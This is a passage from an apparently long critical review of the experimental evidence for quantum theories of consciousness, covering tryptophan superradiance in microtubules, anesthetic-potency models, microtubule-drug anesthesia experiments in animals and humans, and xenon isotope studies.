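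At 280 nanometers, the yield is 66 percent higher in microtubules than in separate tubulins, but tyrosine absorbs about half of the light at that wavelength, and the team had to correct for it. At 295 nanometers, where almost only tryptophan absorbs, the increase is 35 percent, and the error ranges nearly touch. Microtubules also scatter a lot of light, so their yields are midpoints between estimates with and without a correction for scattering. Echternach reports an increase of 160 percent, but this compares the corrected figure for microtubules with an uncorrected 6.8 percent for tubulin.

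A higher yield can also come from smaller losses. Babcock and colleagues themselves note that the yield of tryptophan in different proteins ranges from about a tenth of its value in water to nearly three times that value, or roughly 1 to 39 percent. The surroundings of each tryptophan can strongly affect its yield, and they may change when tubulins join into a tube. The microtubule samples also contained paclitaxel, added to keep them stable. The team considers smaller losses unlikely because tubulin seems to lose more energy than free tryptophan does, and a microtubule is more complicated still. But more complicated surroundings don't necessarily cause larger losses.

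Measuring how long the fluorescence lasts would help to separate the two explanations. With the rates that Babcock and colleagues use, the rise from 12.4 percent for free tryptophan to 17.6 percent for microtubules could come from faster emission, with Γ 1.5 times larger, or from smaller losses, with Γ_nr a third lower. The excitation would last about 6 percent less time in the first case and about 40 percent longer in the second. The team did not make this measurement, which would have needed more than one instrument. They also warn that tryptophan's fluorescence does not fade at a single steady rate, so the result would be hard to interpret.

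The much larger numbers that supporters often quote come from the team's model of centrioles, which are barrels of 27 microtubules that help organize cell division, and of microtubule bundles in axons. In a perfectly regular centriole with more than 100,000 tryptophans, the brightest state would emit light almost 4,000 times faster than one tryptophan. In large axon bundles, it would emit almost 7,000 times faster. The team had no measured yields for either structure, because larger samples scatter too much light and are hard to purify.

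These factors depend heavily on regularity. When Babcock and colleagues gave the tryptophans in the model slightly different energies, with a spread about equal to the thermal energy at room temperature, the factor for a centriole dropped from about 3,600 to about 20. The predicted quantum yield hardly changed, because the irregularities spread the brightness over many states of similar energy, all of which a warm sample occupies anyway. A measured yield is therefore very little evidence about whether a large shared state exists, since the predicted yield was nearly the same after that state lost more than 99 percent of its enhancement. Supporters nevertheless cite the stable yield as evidence that the quantum effect is robust.

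Roeloffs and Tuszynski suggest that superradiance could survive thermal disturbance because the emission would take about 0.2 picoseconds, while the disturbance takes about 10. However, emission ends the excitation, and Orch OR needs a state that lasts until gravity collapses it.

It also isn't clear that superradiance of this kind is quantum in a sense that matters for these theories. A group of ordinary radio antennas driven in step can also radiate faster than one antenna alone. According to Echternach, two other reviews from 2026 also treat it as an open question whether the optical results need a quantum explanation of collective states or classical physics of light and molecules is enough.

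### Why ultraviolet light matters

These effects begin when tryptophan absorbs ultraviolet light, but the inside of the skull is dark, and body heat is far too weak to take the light's place. Babcock and colleagues suggest, as a possible source, the extremely faint light that living cells emit when reactive forms of oxygen attack their molecules. But the studies they cite for ultraviolet emission used yeast, and the emission was stronger while the cells were multiplying, which mature neurons don't do. They acknowledge that the connection between metabolism, this faint light and tryptophan networks is "far from clear".

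The plant protein UVR8 uses a network of tryptophans to detect the ultraviolet in sunlight and trigger a response in the plant. *A leap in quantum efficiency through light harvesting in photoreceptor UVR8* reports that of every 100 photons UVR8 absorbs, 35 directly excite the tryptophans that start the response, and another 38 contribute because outlying tryptophans pass their energy inward. Energy transfer between tryptophans can therefore be useful to an organism, but for tubulin, nobody has found a comparable signal or a reliable source of light.

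Babcock and colleagues propose that large protein structures might limit damage by re-emitting as light more of the ultraviolet energy they absorb, leaving less in the protein. This protection might matter in diseases such as Alzheimer's, but it would not require the light to carry information or be involved in consciousness.

### Electrical resonances in microtubules and cultured neurons

A group led by Anirban Bandyopadhyay has studied microtubules with electric signals instead of light. Since 2013 it has reported that microtubules respond especially strongly at certain frequencies in the kilohertz, megahertz, gigahertz and terahertz ranges. The peaks reportedly form a repeating pattern of three groups of three. The group also found that microtubules conduct less when dried and that their conductivity recovers when water returns. Measurements at low temperature showed signs that Echternach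 describes as consistent with quantum interference.

These reports have strongly influenced Orch OR. *Quantum theories of consciousness* explains that the 2014 version's coherence time, a ten-millionth of a second, comes from the group's 10-megahertz resonance. If that resonance turned out to be an artifact, the theory would lose its main reason for the shorter time.

A resonance does not have to be quantum, though. Guitar strings and radio circuits also respond strongly at particular frequencies. At 10 megahertz, the smallest energy an oscillation can gain or lose is about 650,000 times less than the thermal energy at body temperature, so it would probably behave like an ordinary classical vibration. Quantum behavior is more plausible at several terahertz, where the two energies are similar. Electrical measurements on wet proteins can also pick up signals from the salt solution, the contacts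 or the wiring, which is a good reason for a second laboratory to repeat them with its own equipment.

In the work most relevant to the brain, the group drove microtubules in cultured living neurons at their resonance frequencies and reported changes in when the neurons fired. Wiest describes the resonance as "spanning across multiple neurons and controlling membrane voltage". If other laboratories confirmed this, it would support the idea that microtubules influence firing, but it would not establish that the influence is quantum. An applied electric signal can also act directly on the cell membrane and its ion channels, so the experiment would need controls in which neurons receive the same signal while their microtubules are disrupted.

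As of 2026, no independent group appears to have confirmed these results. Echternach, who wants more research on quantum effects in microtubules, says that the electrical results come largely from one group and have not yet been replicated. *Quantum theories of consciousness* says much the same about the work on cultured neurons. The theory relies heavily on these results, so the lack of confirmation thirteen years after the first reports is a serious weakness.

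### The models that match anesthetic potency

If anesthetics work by disturbing microtubules, stronger anesthetics should disturb them more at the same concentration. According to *Quantum theories of consciousness*, only computer models have shown this relationship so far.

Travis Craddock and colleagues published the main models of how anesthetics act on tubulin in 2015 and 2017. In the 2015 simulations, anesthetics settled in tubulin's oily pockets and moved the nearby rings by 0.05 to 0.1 nanometers, as Echternach reports. The 2017 study examined the joint oscillations of dipoles in tubulin's rings. Craddock and colleagues predicted where each gas would bind, calculated how easily an electric field distorts its electron cloud, and worked out how the gas would change the oscillations. For eight anesthetics, the size of the calculated change followed their clinical potency. Wiest says that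 the models essentially reproduce the Meyer–Overton correlation between potency and solubility in oil, and that this is true of no other proposed target.

Oil solubility alone could produce much of this match. These gases dissolve in oil largely because of London forces, which are stronger for molecules whose electron clouds distort easily. In the model, the same property determines how much a gas disturbs the rings. A gas that dissolves well in oil should therefore also disturb the modeled oscillations, whether or not tubulin has any role in anesthesia. Since oil solubility already predicts potency, the model's results will tend to predict it too.

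The same problem arises with a real protein, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow. In 1984 the biophysicists Nicholas Franks and William Lieb found that anesthetics with a huge range of potencies inhibit this enzyme at about the concentrations that anesthetize animals, yet it plays no part in human consciousness. If Wiest means that only tubulin can reproduce the correlation, the enzyme is also a counterexample to his claim.

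Modelers could test whether tubulin is special by running the same calculation on unrelated proteins with oily pockets. If the results for those proteins matched potency equally well, the tubulin result would lose most of its value as evidence. Modelers could also focus on known exceptions to the Meyer–Overton rule, where solubility does not predict potency. The 2017 study made the right kind of comparison by including some gases that are not anesthetics, but separating the two explanations would take many more such cases.

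The 2023 experiment does not confirm the potency models because it measured energy transfer rather than the modeled oscillations, it used only two anesthetics, and its simulations showed no preferred binding site.

### Direct tests proposed in 2026

Echternach argues that researchers should now measure coherence in microtubules directly instead of continuing to calculate it. He proposes six experiments and says which result would count against each prediction:

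| What researchers would measure | Result that would count against the prediction |
|---|---|
| Coherence time, using ultrafast laser pulses | No coherence above the noise, or always less than 10^-13 seconds |
| Quantum yield and fluorescence lifetime with isoflurane, propofol and xenon | No change at clinical doses |
| Quantum yield after replacing particular tryptophans | No change |
| Quantum yield after drying, in other solvents and in heavy water | No change |
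| How strongly water close to the protein weakens electric forces | About the same as ordinary water |
| Magnetic signals from tryptophan before and after assembly | No change beyond the effect of local surroundings |

The most direct experiment uses two-dimensional electronic spectroscopy, in which a series of laser pulses excites the sample and then probes it after a short, adjustable delay. This produces a map of the frequencies the sample absorbed and those it later emitted. If the energy is in a superposition of two states, certain spots on the map alternately brighten and dim as the delay increases, and this oscillation fades as coherence is lost. The same technique produced the early photosynthesis results, which researchers later attributed mostly to molecular vibrations, so the microtubule experiment would need to control for these.

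Echternach hopes to find coherence lasting up to tens of picoseconds. This would be remarkable for a protein, but 10 picoseconds is 10,000 times shorter than the fast version of Orch OR requires. His threshold for success is even shorter, at 10^-13 seconds. A result slightly above that threshold would disprove Tegmark's estimate as a general upper limit, but it would not make Orch OR more workable.

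Two of the other tests would be informative mainly if they found no change in quantum yield. Replacing a tryptophan removes one of the molecules that emit light, and drying a protein changes those molecules' surroundings. Either could alter the quantum yield even if every tryptophan acted alone, so a change would not be evidence of a shared quantum state.

The anesthetic test is closer to the theory's claims about consciousness. *Quantum theories of consciousness* recommends testing several anesthetics over a range of concentrations and publishing the analysis plan in advance. The damping should increase with the dose, and clinically more potent drugs should produce the same damping at lower concentrations. If the drugs damped the signal in the wrong order, or only at doses far above clinical ones, that would count against damping as the cause of anesthesia. The test should also include picrotoxin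 and oil-soluble compounds that don't anesthetize. If these damped the signal just as much, the signal would not be a useful marker of consciousness.

A clear negative result in the optical tests would count most against proposals that rely on excited tryptophans. It would count less against Orch OR, because Hameroff and Penrose now favor magnetic dipoles, which need no ultraviolet light and which these laser pulses would not detect. Before anyone runs the experiments, supporters would have to say which quantum state they expect to find and how long it should last.

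## Anesthesia experiments with drugs that act on microtubules

Animal experiments can test whether microtubules affect consciousness without detecting a quantum state. An experimenter gives an animal a drug that binds to microtubules and checks whether a general anesthetic then works differently. Most of the suitable drugs are chemotherapy drugs that interfere with the rebuilding of microtubules during cell division. Stabilizers, such as the epothilones and taxanes, stop microtubules from coming apart, while destabilizers, such as vinblastine, stop them from assembling.

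Supporters of Orch OR expect drugs that stabilize microtubules to make anesthetics less effective, and *Quantum theories of consciousness* lists this among the theory's testable predictions. The informal reasoning is that if anesthetics work by disturbing microtubules, stabilizing the microtubules may protect them. Nobody appears to have calculated what a stabilizer would do to the quantum state that the theory requires.

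### The rat experiment

The best-known test comes from Wiest's laboratory. In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied eight male rats and used loss of the righting reflex as the sign of unconsciousness. They put each rat in a chamber with 4 percent isoflurane in oxygen, turned it onto its back, and recorded when it first failed to get all four paws on the floor within 30 seconds.

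After each test, the rat received an injection. At first this contained only the solvent, a mixture of saline and DMSO. After three to six sessions, one injection also contained epothilone B, at 0.75 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Epothilones reach the brain more easily than older stabilizers, and in earlier measurements the drug was still in the brain 16 days after an injection. The team kept testing each rat every two days for another 8 to 11 sessions. Two of the rats received a second dose after 14 days. The people who timed the rats did not know which injection contained the drug, how many doses there would be or when the experiment would end.

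On average, the rats took 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex after the drug than before it (p = 0.0016, 95 percent confidence interval 37 to 109 seconds). Seven of the eight took longer. The standardized effect size, Cohen's d, was 1.9, so the difference was nearly twice the typical spread between rats. Researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large.

Khan and colleagues concluded that isoflurane causes unconsciousness at least partly by binding to microtubules. Neuroscience News went further with its headline, *Study Supports Quantum Basis of Consciousness in the Brain*.

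### Did the rats simply get used to isoflurane?

Every rat had its drug sessions after its control sessions, so anything that changes with repeated anesthesia would look like an effect of the drug. Blinding the testers to the injections does not solve this problem. The control sessions were also further apart, at 3.1 days on average, while the sessions after the drug were exactly 2 days apart.

Khan and colleagues had data on this from four older rats that never received epothilone. Over about 70 days, these rats also became slower, by 69 seconds between the early and late sessions (p = 0.009), or 109 seconds without one outlier. After a 41-day break, they were still 40 seconds slower than in their first sessions. The two 69-second figures match by coincidence, but these rats show that this much slowing can occur without epothilone. They took longer to slow down than the rats given epothilone,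 though they had about 16 sessions each before the break, close to the 14 that each rat given epothilone had in total.

The team argues that tolerance, meaning growing resistance from repeated exposure, cannot explain the whole effect. During the control sessions, the eight rats became slightly faster, by 1.3 seconds per day. Because those sessions were farther apart than the later ones, the team also analyzed only the pairs of control sessions exactly two days apart. In these pairs, the rats slowed by an average of 2.5 seconds per day. At that rate, tolerance would account for 40 of the 69 seconds over 16 days, leaving 29 for the drug. The researchers call this their most conservative estimate and think tolerance may account for less, because the same calculation for the undrugged rats gave a speed-up of 11.5 seconds per day.

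But 40 seconds is not a safe upper limit. The figure of 2.5 seconds per day comes from only 20 pairs of sessions, and its confidence interval runs from −10.5 to +14.5. Over 16 days, that is anything from a 168-second speed-up to a 232-second slowdown. The method also implied that the undrugged rats should get faster, but they got slower over the following weeks. It seems to miss whatever makes rats more resistant in the long run.

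Another estimate comes from the long-run trend in the undrugged rats. Before their break, they slowed by 0.97 seconds per day, or 16 seconds over 16 days. After the break, with sessions 2.65 days apart, they slowed by 4.5 seconds per day, or 72 seconds over the same period. Neither schedule exactly matches that of the drugged rats. On these figures, tolerance could explain a small part of the effect or all of it.

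The pattern over time raises the same doubt. If epothilone had a steady effect, the rats should have become slower soon after the injection and then stayed at that level. Instead they continued to slow by 4.5 seconds per day, the same rate as the undrugged rats after their break. The tests took place about ten days after the dose on average, so this daily slowing alone would add about 47 seconds to the average. The rate is uncertain, and either tolerance or a drug effect that builds up slowly could produce this pattern.

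The size of the effect also depends on a few sessions. When the team excluded eight outliers from the 76 sessions after the drug, the difference remained statistically significant (p = 0.005), but its confidence interval dropped to between 13 and 43 seconds, a range that includes the 40 seconds estimated for tolerance. The claim that tolerance is too small to explain the result therefore holds only with the outliers included. There is a case for keeping them, since an effective drug might produce unusually long times.

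Another difficulty is the dose of isoflurane. Mice lose the righting reflex at around 1 percent, and rats need a broadly similar concentration. At 4 percent, the delay depends largely on how fast the gas reaches the brain, which depends on how the animal breathes. Khan and colleagues point out that epothilone B can cause fatigue but not overexcitement, so its side effects should not keep a rat awake. But a tired rat might breathe more slowly and therefore take in the gas more slowly.

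A second group of rats on the same schedule, injected with only the solvent, would have answered most of these questions. Without that control group, the experiment justifies further study but doesn't establish that the drug had any effect.

### The mouse experiment

Li, You and colleagues (2025), in *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice*, did include such groups. They randomly assigned male mice to receive a drug or saline, with 11 or 12 mice in each group. After two to five weeks of injections, experimenters who did not know the assignments raised the isoflurane concentration from 0.4 to 1.4 percent in steps of 0.1, with 15 minutes at each step. The team calculated the EC50, the concentration at which half of the mice lose the righting reflex, from the share that had lost it at each step. A lower EC50 means the mice are more sensitive to the anesthetic.

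| Animals | Drug | Action on microtubules | Treatment | Effect on isoflurane sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 rats | Epothilone B | Stabilizes | 0.75 mg/kg once (twice in two rats) | Less sensitive: reflex lost 69 seconds later |
| 12 mice | Epothilone D | Stabilizes | 2 mg/kg daily for 2 weeks | More sensitive: EC50 0.75%, against 0.97% with saline |
| 11 mice | Paclitaxel | Stabilizes | 20 mg/kg three times a week for 4 weeks | Slightly less sensitive: EC50 1.05%, against 0.98% |
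| 11 mice | Vinblastine | Destabilizes | 0.2 mg/kg daily for 5 weeks | More sensitive: EC50 0.74%, against 0.98% |

Epothilone D is a close chemical relative of the drug in the rat study and also enters the brain, but it had the opposite effect, lowering the required anesthetic concentration by 23 percent. Vinblastine, which acts on microtubules in the opposite way to epothilone D, lowered it by almost the same amount. Paclitaxel raised it, as supporters of Orch OR predict, but only by 7 percent, or 0.07 percentage points, which is less than one step between the concentrations tested.

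The team also timed the mice at a constant 1.2 percent, which is closer to what the rat study measured. Mice on epothilone D tended to lose the reflex sooner (p = 0.08) and regain it later (p = 0.09). Neither difference was statistically significant, but both were in the opposite direction from the rat result, so the choice of measure probably doesn't explain the conflict. Paclitaxel made no clear difference to either time.

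### Could dose or design explain the conflict?

The mice on epothilone D received 28 milligrams per kilogram in total, about 37 times as much as a rat that had one dose of epothilone B. The comparison is rough because the two compounds differ in strength, but the treatments were clearly very different. A higher dose of a stabilizer also does not always produce more of the same effect. According to *Epothilone D alters normal growth, viability and microtubule dependent intracellular functions*, 0.1 nanomolar of the drug raised the amount of MAP2, a protein that helps stabilize microtubules in dendrites, in cultured neurons, while 100 nanomolar reduced it.

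A defender of the rat result could therefore suggest that a small dose protects microtubules and weeks of large doses harm them. This explanation is possible but post hoc, and testing it would require several doses of the same drug in the same species. Rats and mice may also respond differently, and Li and colleagues tested their mice about a day after the last injection, whereas the rats' last test came up to 22 days after their dose.

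The saline control is weakest for paclitaxel, which hardly dissolves in water. The team dissolved it in alcohol and a castor-oil derivative before diluting it with saline. By their recipe, each injection contained about 1.3 grams of alcohol per kilogram of body weight, equivalent to six or seven drinks for a person. The control mice got no alcohol. Regular exposure to alcohol can cause resistance to anesthetics, and this might be enough to explain a change of 7 percent. The epothilone D injections contained about an eighth as much alcohol, and the vinblastine injections contained none. Li and colleagues agree that a matching solvent would have been a better control.

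Epothilone D may also have complicated the results by making the mice breathe less. Blood from four treated mice was more acidic than blood from controls and contained about a quarter more carbon dioxide. However, the team took these samples while the mice were under 2 percent isoflurane, which suppresses breathing, so greater sensitivity to the anesthetic could have caused the blood changes rather than resulted from them.

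Vinblastine enters the brain poorly, and Li and colleagues took their dosing schedule from a study of the movement problems it causes. A mouse with weak muscles or damaged nerves may fail to right itself while it is still aware. Yet the vinblastine mice also regained the righting reflex sooner than controls once the isoflurane stopped. Muscle weakness doesn't explain that, and neither does a simple increase in sensitivity to isoflurane, which should have kept them anesthetized for longer.

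Even with these faults, the mouse experiment gives better evidence than the rat experiment about whether such drugs change sensitivity to isoflurane. It used random assignment and a control group for each batch of mice. The two saline groups, tested about three months apart, had nearly the same EC50 (0.97 and 0.98 percent), but the team reports that their times to lose and regain the reflex at a fixed concentration differed greatly. Results based on such times alone, including the rat result, should therefore be treated with caution.

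### Is this a replication?

*Quantum theories of consciousness* states that a mouse study by Li and colleagues "broadly replicated and extended" the finding that stabilizers make animals harder to anesthetize. This is misleading, because the stabilizer most similar to the one in the rat study made the mice easier to anesthetize.

In *Conscious active inference II*, Wiest writes that the mouse study "dramatically confirmed" that drugs acting on microtubules interact with isoflurane. This wording is more accurate because it doesn't specify the direction of the interaction, but it also makes the claim much weaker. If greater and lesser sensitivity to isoflurane both count as confirmation, only a finding of no change could count against the theory.

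That standard would be easy to meet, because many treatments alter sensitivity to anesthetics. Li and colleagues also gave one group morphine for two weeks and found an EC50 of 1.16 percent, compared with 0.97 percent for saline. Morphine produced more resistance than any of the microtubule drugs in the study. The team included it because it affects some proteins associated with microtubules, but it also acts on opioid receptors and GABA signaling.

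### Tadpoles

An older experiment supports the original prediction more clearly. In *Direct Modulation of Microtubule Stability Contributes to Anthracene General Anesthesia*, Emerson, Weiser and colleagues (2013) studied 1-aminoanthracene, a fluorescent compound that anesthetizes tadpoles. To find out what it binds to, they made a version that attaches permanently to nearby proteins under near-ultraviolet light. They gave this version to albino tadpoles and shone the light on the front of the brain, and the tadpoles stopped moving. They found that the compound had attached to the protein beta-tubulin in the brain tissue.

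In a test tube, the compound attached close to the place where colchicine binds, and like colchicine it prevented tubulin from assembling into microtubules. The team then kept tadpoles in water containing epothilone D or discodermolide, another stabilizer, for an hour before giving them 1-aminoanthracene. Immobilizing these tadpoles took a significantly higher concentration of 1-aminoanthracene. Epothilone D also weakened the effect of allopregnanolone, a steroid anesthetic that may bind at the same place on tubulin.

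These results are consistent with each other, since 1-aminoanthracene interferes with microtubule assembly and drugs with the opposite action counteract it. But they are weak evidence about isoflurane, because nobody has shown that its anesthetic effect depends on stopping microtubule assembly. 1-aminoanthracene also strengthens the response of GABA receptors, as many anesthetics do, so tubulin is unlikely to be its only target. Immobility in a tadpole is even weaker evidence of lost awareness than loss of the righting reflex in a rat.

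Apart from epothilone D in mice, the animal results follow a pattern. Stabilizers made tadpoles and rats more resistant to anesthesia and mice slightly more resistant, while a destabilizer made mice more sensitive. A supporter can reasonably say that one exception, after weeks of heavy dosing, does not refute the idea. But the results for rats and for paclitaxel in mice have plausible explanations that don't involve microtubules. The epothilone D experiment is also the only one in which researchers compared a brain-penetrating stabilizer with a separate control group under isoflurane.

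### Surgical patients

A report about breast cancer patients prompted the rat study. In 2015 Linganna and colleagues compared the records of patients who had received taxanes before surgery with the records of those who had not. According to Khan and colleagues, blood pressure rose significantly more in the taxane group when the surgeon made the incision, and this group needed significantly more opioid painkillers. Heart rate and the amount of anesthetic received did not differ significantly between the groups.

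If taxanes protected consciousness from anesthesia, the most likely sign would be that patients needed more anesthetic. Blood pressure and opioid use are more closely related to pain. Taxanes often damage nerves in the hands and feet, and any resulting pain could increase the need for painkillers without any change in the brain. Most taxanes also enter the brain poorly. Because patients weren't randomly assigned to treatments, the groups may have differed in other ways too, and Khan and colleagues say that the mixture of illnesses, anesthetics and taxanes makes it difficult to draw firm conclusions.

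Wu, Fu and colleagues (2018) found an effect in the opposite direction. *Effects of neoadjuvant chemotherapy on the depth of total intravenous anesthesia* followed 55 patients through breast surgery, about half of whom had received chemotherapy that included the taxane docetaxel. The anesthetists adjusted the dose of propofol, an injected anesthetic, to keep a brain-wave measure within a set range. Such a measure tracks consciousness more closely than blood pressure does. The chemotherapy patients needed about 14 percent less propofol (8.0 against 9.3 milligrams per kilogram per hour), and the two groups' opioid doses did not differ significantly.

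Wu and colleagues suggest that chemotherapy slows the breakdown of anesthetics in the liver or makes a damaged nervous system more sensitive to them. Their patients had received two other cancer drugs along with docetaxel, so the study can't isolate docetaxel's effect either. The same team earlier found that chemotherapy patients needed more anesthetic, while three studies by other researchers found that they needed less. The human evidence so far is inconclusive.

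### Why a clear result would still not be evidence of quantum effects

A treatment can change how an animal responds to an anesthetic without acting on the anesthetic's target. *Microglia facilitate and stabilize the response to general anesthesia* reports that mice take longer to go under and wake up earlier after losing their microglia, the immune cells of the brain, yet few people would conclude from this that consciousness resides in microglia. Similarly, even if a large, well-controlled study found that epothilone always made animals harder to anesthetize, that would not by itself show that isoflurane works by acting on microtubules.

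Some of these other effects are larger than anything the microtubule drugs have produced. *Altered Anesthetic Sensitivity of Mice Lacking Ndufs4* describes mice that lack one protein in their mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. Their EC50 for isoflurane was 0.44 percent, compared with 1.23 percent in normal littermates. A mutation that weakens one kind of sodium channel lowered the EC50 from 1.2 to 0.74 percent, according to *Reduced Nav1.6 Sodium Channel Activity in Mice Increases In Vivo Sensitivity*.

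Microtubules could also influence anesthesia through their ordinary role in transporting material within neurons. A stabilizer that stays in the brain for weeks might change how much material reaches the synapses, making them stronger or weaker. That would change how readily neurons fire, and so how much isoflurane it takes to disrupt communication between brain areas. In most standard theories, this disruption ends consciousness.

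Wiest objects that isoflurane's known effects on synapses do not seem to involve microtubules. Khan and colleagues cite experiments that traced those effects mainly to syntaxin 1A, a protein that helps release signaling chemicals, and to mitochondria. The objection is fair, but it covers only isoflurane's own effects on synapses. Epothilone might alter synapses by itself, days before the rat breathes any isoflurane, and so change the rat's sensitivity to the anesthetic.

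Anesthetics can also affect microtubules indirectly. The protein tau attaches to microtubules and stabilizes them, but it works less well when enzymes add phosphate groups to it. *Transient changes in white matter microstructure during general anesthesia* cites a study in which sevoflurane, a gas similar to isoflurane, increased these phosphate groups in mice within an hour, though the increase was gone a day later. A drug that stabilizes microtubules might compensate for the weakened tau. The change in tau is probably too slow to explain why a rat loses its reflex within minutes, but it could contribute to changes over repeated sessions.

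The drugs may act more directly, by competing with isoflurane for space on the protein. In simulations by Kalra and colleagues, isoflurane's binding sites included those where taxanes and vinblastine attach. A stabilizer might therefore keep some isoflurane off the microtubule. That would support the view that isoflurane acts on microtubules, but not that it does so by disturbing a quantum state. Competition also does not explain why vinblastine made mice more sensitive, since it too should block isoflurane at one of these sites.

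The rats given epothilone were awake and righted themselves normally until they breathed isoflurane, which is awkward for the quantum explanation. Epothilone binds to tubulin much more tightly than isoflurane does, so if weak binding is enough to disturb the quantum state, as Wiest thinks, one might expect epothilone to cause unconsciousness by itself. Perhaps it binds too far from the relevant amino acids, or to too few tubulins, to disturb the quantum state, but supporters would have to show this.

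Khan and colleagues argue that their result still favors theories that place consciousness in microtubules, because these theories predicted an effect, whereas standard theories don't specify which molecules an anesthetic acts on. A theory does deserve credit for a risky prediction that comes true, but the credit here is limited because someone who thinks anesthetics disturb microtubules in a purely classical way could just as naturally make the same prediction. The prediction would also carry more weight if supporters had specified beforehand which drugs and doses should produce resistance, and had counted the epothilone D result as a failure.

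### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers would first have to establish that the drugs have a reliable effect. *Parafacial GABAergic neurone ablation induces behavioural resistance to volatile anaesthetic-induced hypnosis* describes a suitable method, although it studied a group of neurons in the brainstem. The researchers kept each mouse at a constant concentration close to the EC50 for four hours. They tested its righting reflex every three minutes during the last two hours, when the speed of its breathing no longer mattered much. This gave about 40 measurements of each mouse's normal sensitivity. They then randomly assigned the mice to treatment or control, and observers who did not know the assignments repeated the test over the following four weeks.

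In a microtubule version, the groups could receive a stabilizer at several doses, a destabilizer, or the same solvent with no drug. All groups would follow the same schedule, so tolerance would affect them equally. The team would also record brain activity rather than rely on the reflex alone. Afterwards, they would measure how much drug had reached the brain and how stable the microtubules had become. *Quantum theories of consciousness* calls for independent laboratories to run such studies and to report negative results too.

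If a stabilizer reliably caused resistance, the next step would be to test whether isoflurane has to bind to tubulin. The GABA receptor mutation that protects mice from etomidate is the model for this test. An equivalent mutation in tubulin would have to block isoflurane without changing the microtubules' stability. Such a mutation will be hard to find if isoflurane binds weakly at many sites, as the simulations suggest.

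To distinguish ordinary from quantum explanations, researchers need treatments that affect the mechanism proposed in one but not the other. They could give animals a drug that slows transport by blocking the motor protein kinesin without binding to tubulin. If this shifted the animals' sensitivity to isoflurane as much as the microtubule drugs do, transport would be a sufficient explanation. They could also compare two stabilizers that have the same effect on microtubule stability, transport and synapses but different effects on the proposed quantum signal, such as the energy transfer between tryptophans. The two drugs should cause equal resistance to isoflurane if the ordinary explanation is right, but the one that better preserves the signal should cause more if the quantum explanation is right.

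Nobody has identified such a pair, and supporters would have to agree beforehand on which signal counts. Khan and colleagues suggest looking for this signal in living animals, as a peak in the spectrum of brain tissue that weakens or shifts under anesthesia. Finding one would be useful, but many molecules in the brain change their behavior under anesthesia, and a spectral peak, like an electrical resonance, need not be quantum. Any drug that binds to a protein also changes the protein's chemistry, and that alone could explain the result. Replacing an atom with a different isotope avoids much of this difficulty, since isotopes of an element can differ in nuclear spin while their chemistry stays almost the same.

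## Nuclear-spin experiments in mice and people

Isotopes of an element differ only in their number of neutrons, which usually has little effect on an atom's chemistry but can change its nuclear spin. Protons and neutrons each have spin, and inside a nucleus they tend to form pairs whose spins cancel. A nucleus with an odd number of protons or neutrons keeps some spin and acts as a very weak magnet.

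The magnetism of a nucleus with spin can influence the spins of nearby electrons, but it has almost no effect on how the atom fits into a protein. If two isotopes of an element affect the brain differently, the cause is therefore probably their spin or their mass. An extra neutron adds about 17 percent to the mass of lithium-6 but less than 1 percent to that of xenon, so heavy elements are better for testing the effect of spin. Even a clear effect of spin would not show that the brain has a large quantum state, because some ordinary chemical reactions also depend on spin.

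### The xenon experiment

Xenon hardly reacts with anything, yet it anesthetizes flies, mice and people. The usual explanation is that it blocks NMDA receptors, channels that excite a neuron when the signaling chemicals glutamate and glycine bind to them. Only two of xenon's nine stable isotopes, xenon-129 and xenon-131, have nuclear spin.

Li, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Nuclear Spin Attenuates the Anesthetic Potency of Xenon Isotopes in Mice*, randomly divided 80 male mice into four groups, one for each isotope. They measured the ED50 for loss of the righting reflex, the same measure as the EC50 in the microtubule-drug experiments. Xenon is a weak anesthetic, so they added 0.5 percent isoflurane to the gas. They also measured the ED50 of isoflurane and used it to calculate how much xenon would be needed without it.

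| Isotope | Nuclear spin | ED50 with isoflurane (measured) | ED50 alone (calculated) | Relative potency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-132 | 0 | 15 ± 4% | 70 ± 4% | 1 |
| Xenon-134 | 0 | 16 ± 5% | 72 ± 5% | 0.97 |
| Xenon-131 | 3/2 | 22 ± 5% | 99 ± 5% | 0.71 |
| Xenon-129 | 1/2 | 23 ± 7% | 105 ± 7% | 0.67 |

Xenon isotopes with nuclear spin were weaker anesthetics than those without. *Xenon Anesthesia and Nuclear Spin Effects in Chiral Systems* (Wang and Ozturk, 2026) gives median doses of 22 percent for isotopes with spin and 15 percent for those without. These doses were measured with isoflurane, so they do not conflict with the larger figures for xenon alone. The paper also describes the isotopes with spin as about 45 percent less potent, but 45 percent is roughly the increase in the required dose. Potency is the inverse of the dose, so it falls by about 30 percent.

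Each calculated dose is about 4.6 times the measured one. This ratio assumes that the effects of the two gases simply add up and that isoflurane supplied about 78 percent of a full anesthetic dose, so xenon supplied only about 22 percent. The experiment's result therefore depends on very accurate control of the isoflurane. By the same arithmetic, a group that received 0.44 percent isoflurane instead of 0.50 would have needed 22 percent xenon instead of 15.

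The assumption that the effects are additive may also be wrong. Wang and Ozturk point out that both gases bind at the glycine site of the NMDA receptor, so a little xenon might displace some isoflurane and weaken its effect.

The stated errors are also a concern, because they are the same for the measured and calculated doses. Multiplying a dose by 4.6 should multiply its error by the same factor, so 70 ± 4 should be about 70 ± 19. In the measured doses, the two kinds of isotope differ by 7 percentage points on average, with a combined error of about 5. Chance could easily produce this difference if the errors are standard errors, but it is an unlikely explanation if they are 95 percent confidence limits.

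The two isotopes with spin have nearly the same potency, and so do the two without, which supports a real effect. The isotopes with spin are also the two lightest of the four, so the experiment doesn't completely separate spin from mass. But a gradual effect of mass would not fit well, because nearly all of the change occurs between xenon-131 and xenon-132, while xenon-132 and xenon-134 are about equally potent. Xenon-130 would be a good control, because it has no spin and its mass lies between those of the two isotopes with spin.

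Other physical differences between the isotopes are tiny. Their nuclei differ slightly in size, but Wang and Ozturk estimate that this changes the atom's volume by at most about one part in 10,000. Li, Lu and colleagues calculated that an electric field distorts the electron clouds of all four isotopes equally easily. This is a problem for the tubulin model whose predictions matched anesthetic potency, because that model relies on how easily the electron clouds distort and would predict no difference between the isotopes.

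Wang and Ozturk cite no replication in the eight years since the experiment. They say that any interpretation, including their own, depends critically on whether the result can be reproduced.

### Three explanations for the difference

None of the three explanations requires microtubules, and only the first makes consciousness itself a quantum process.

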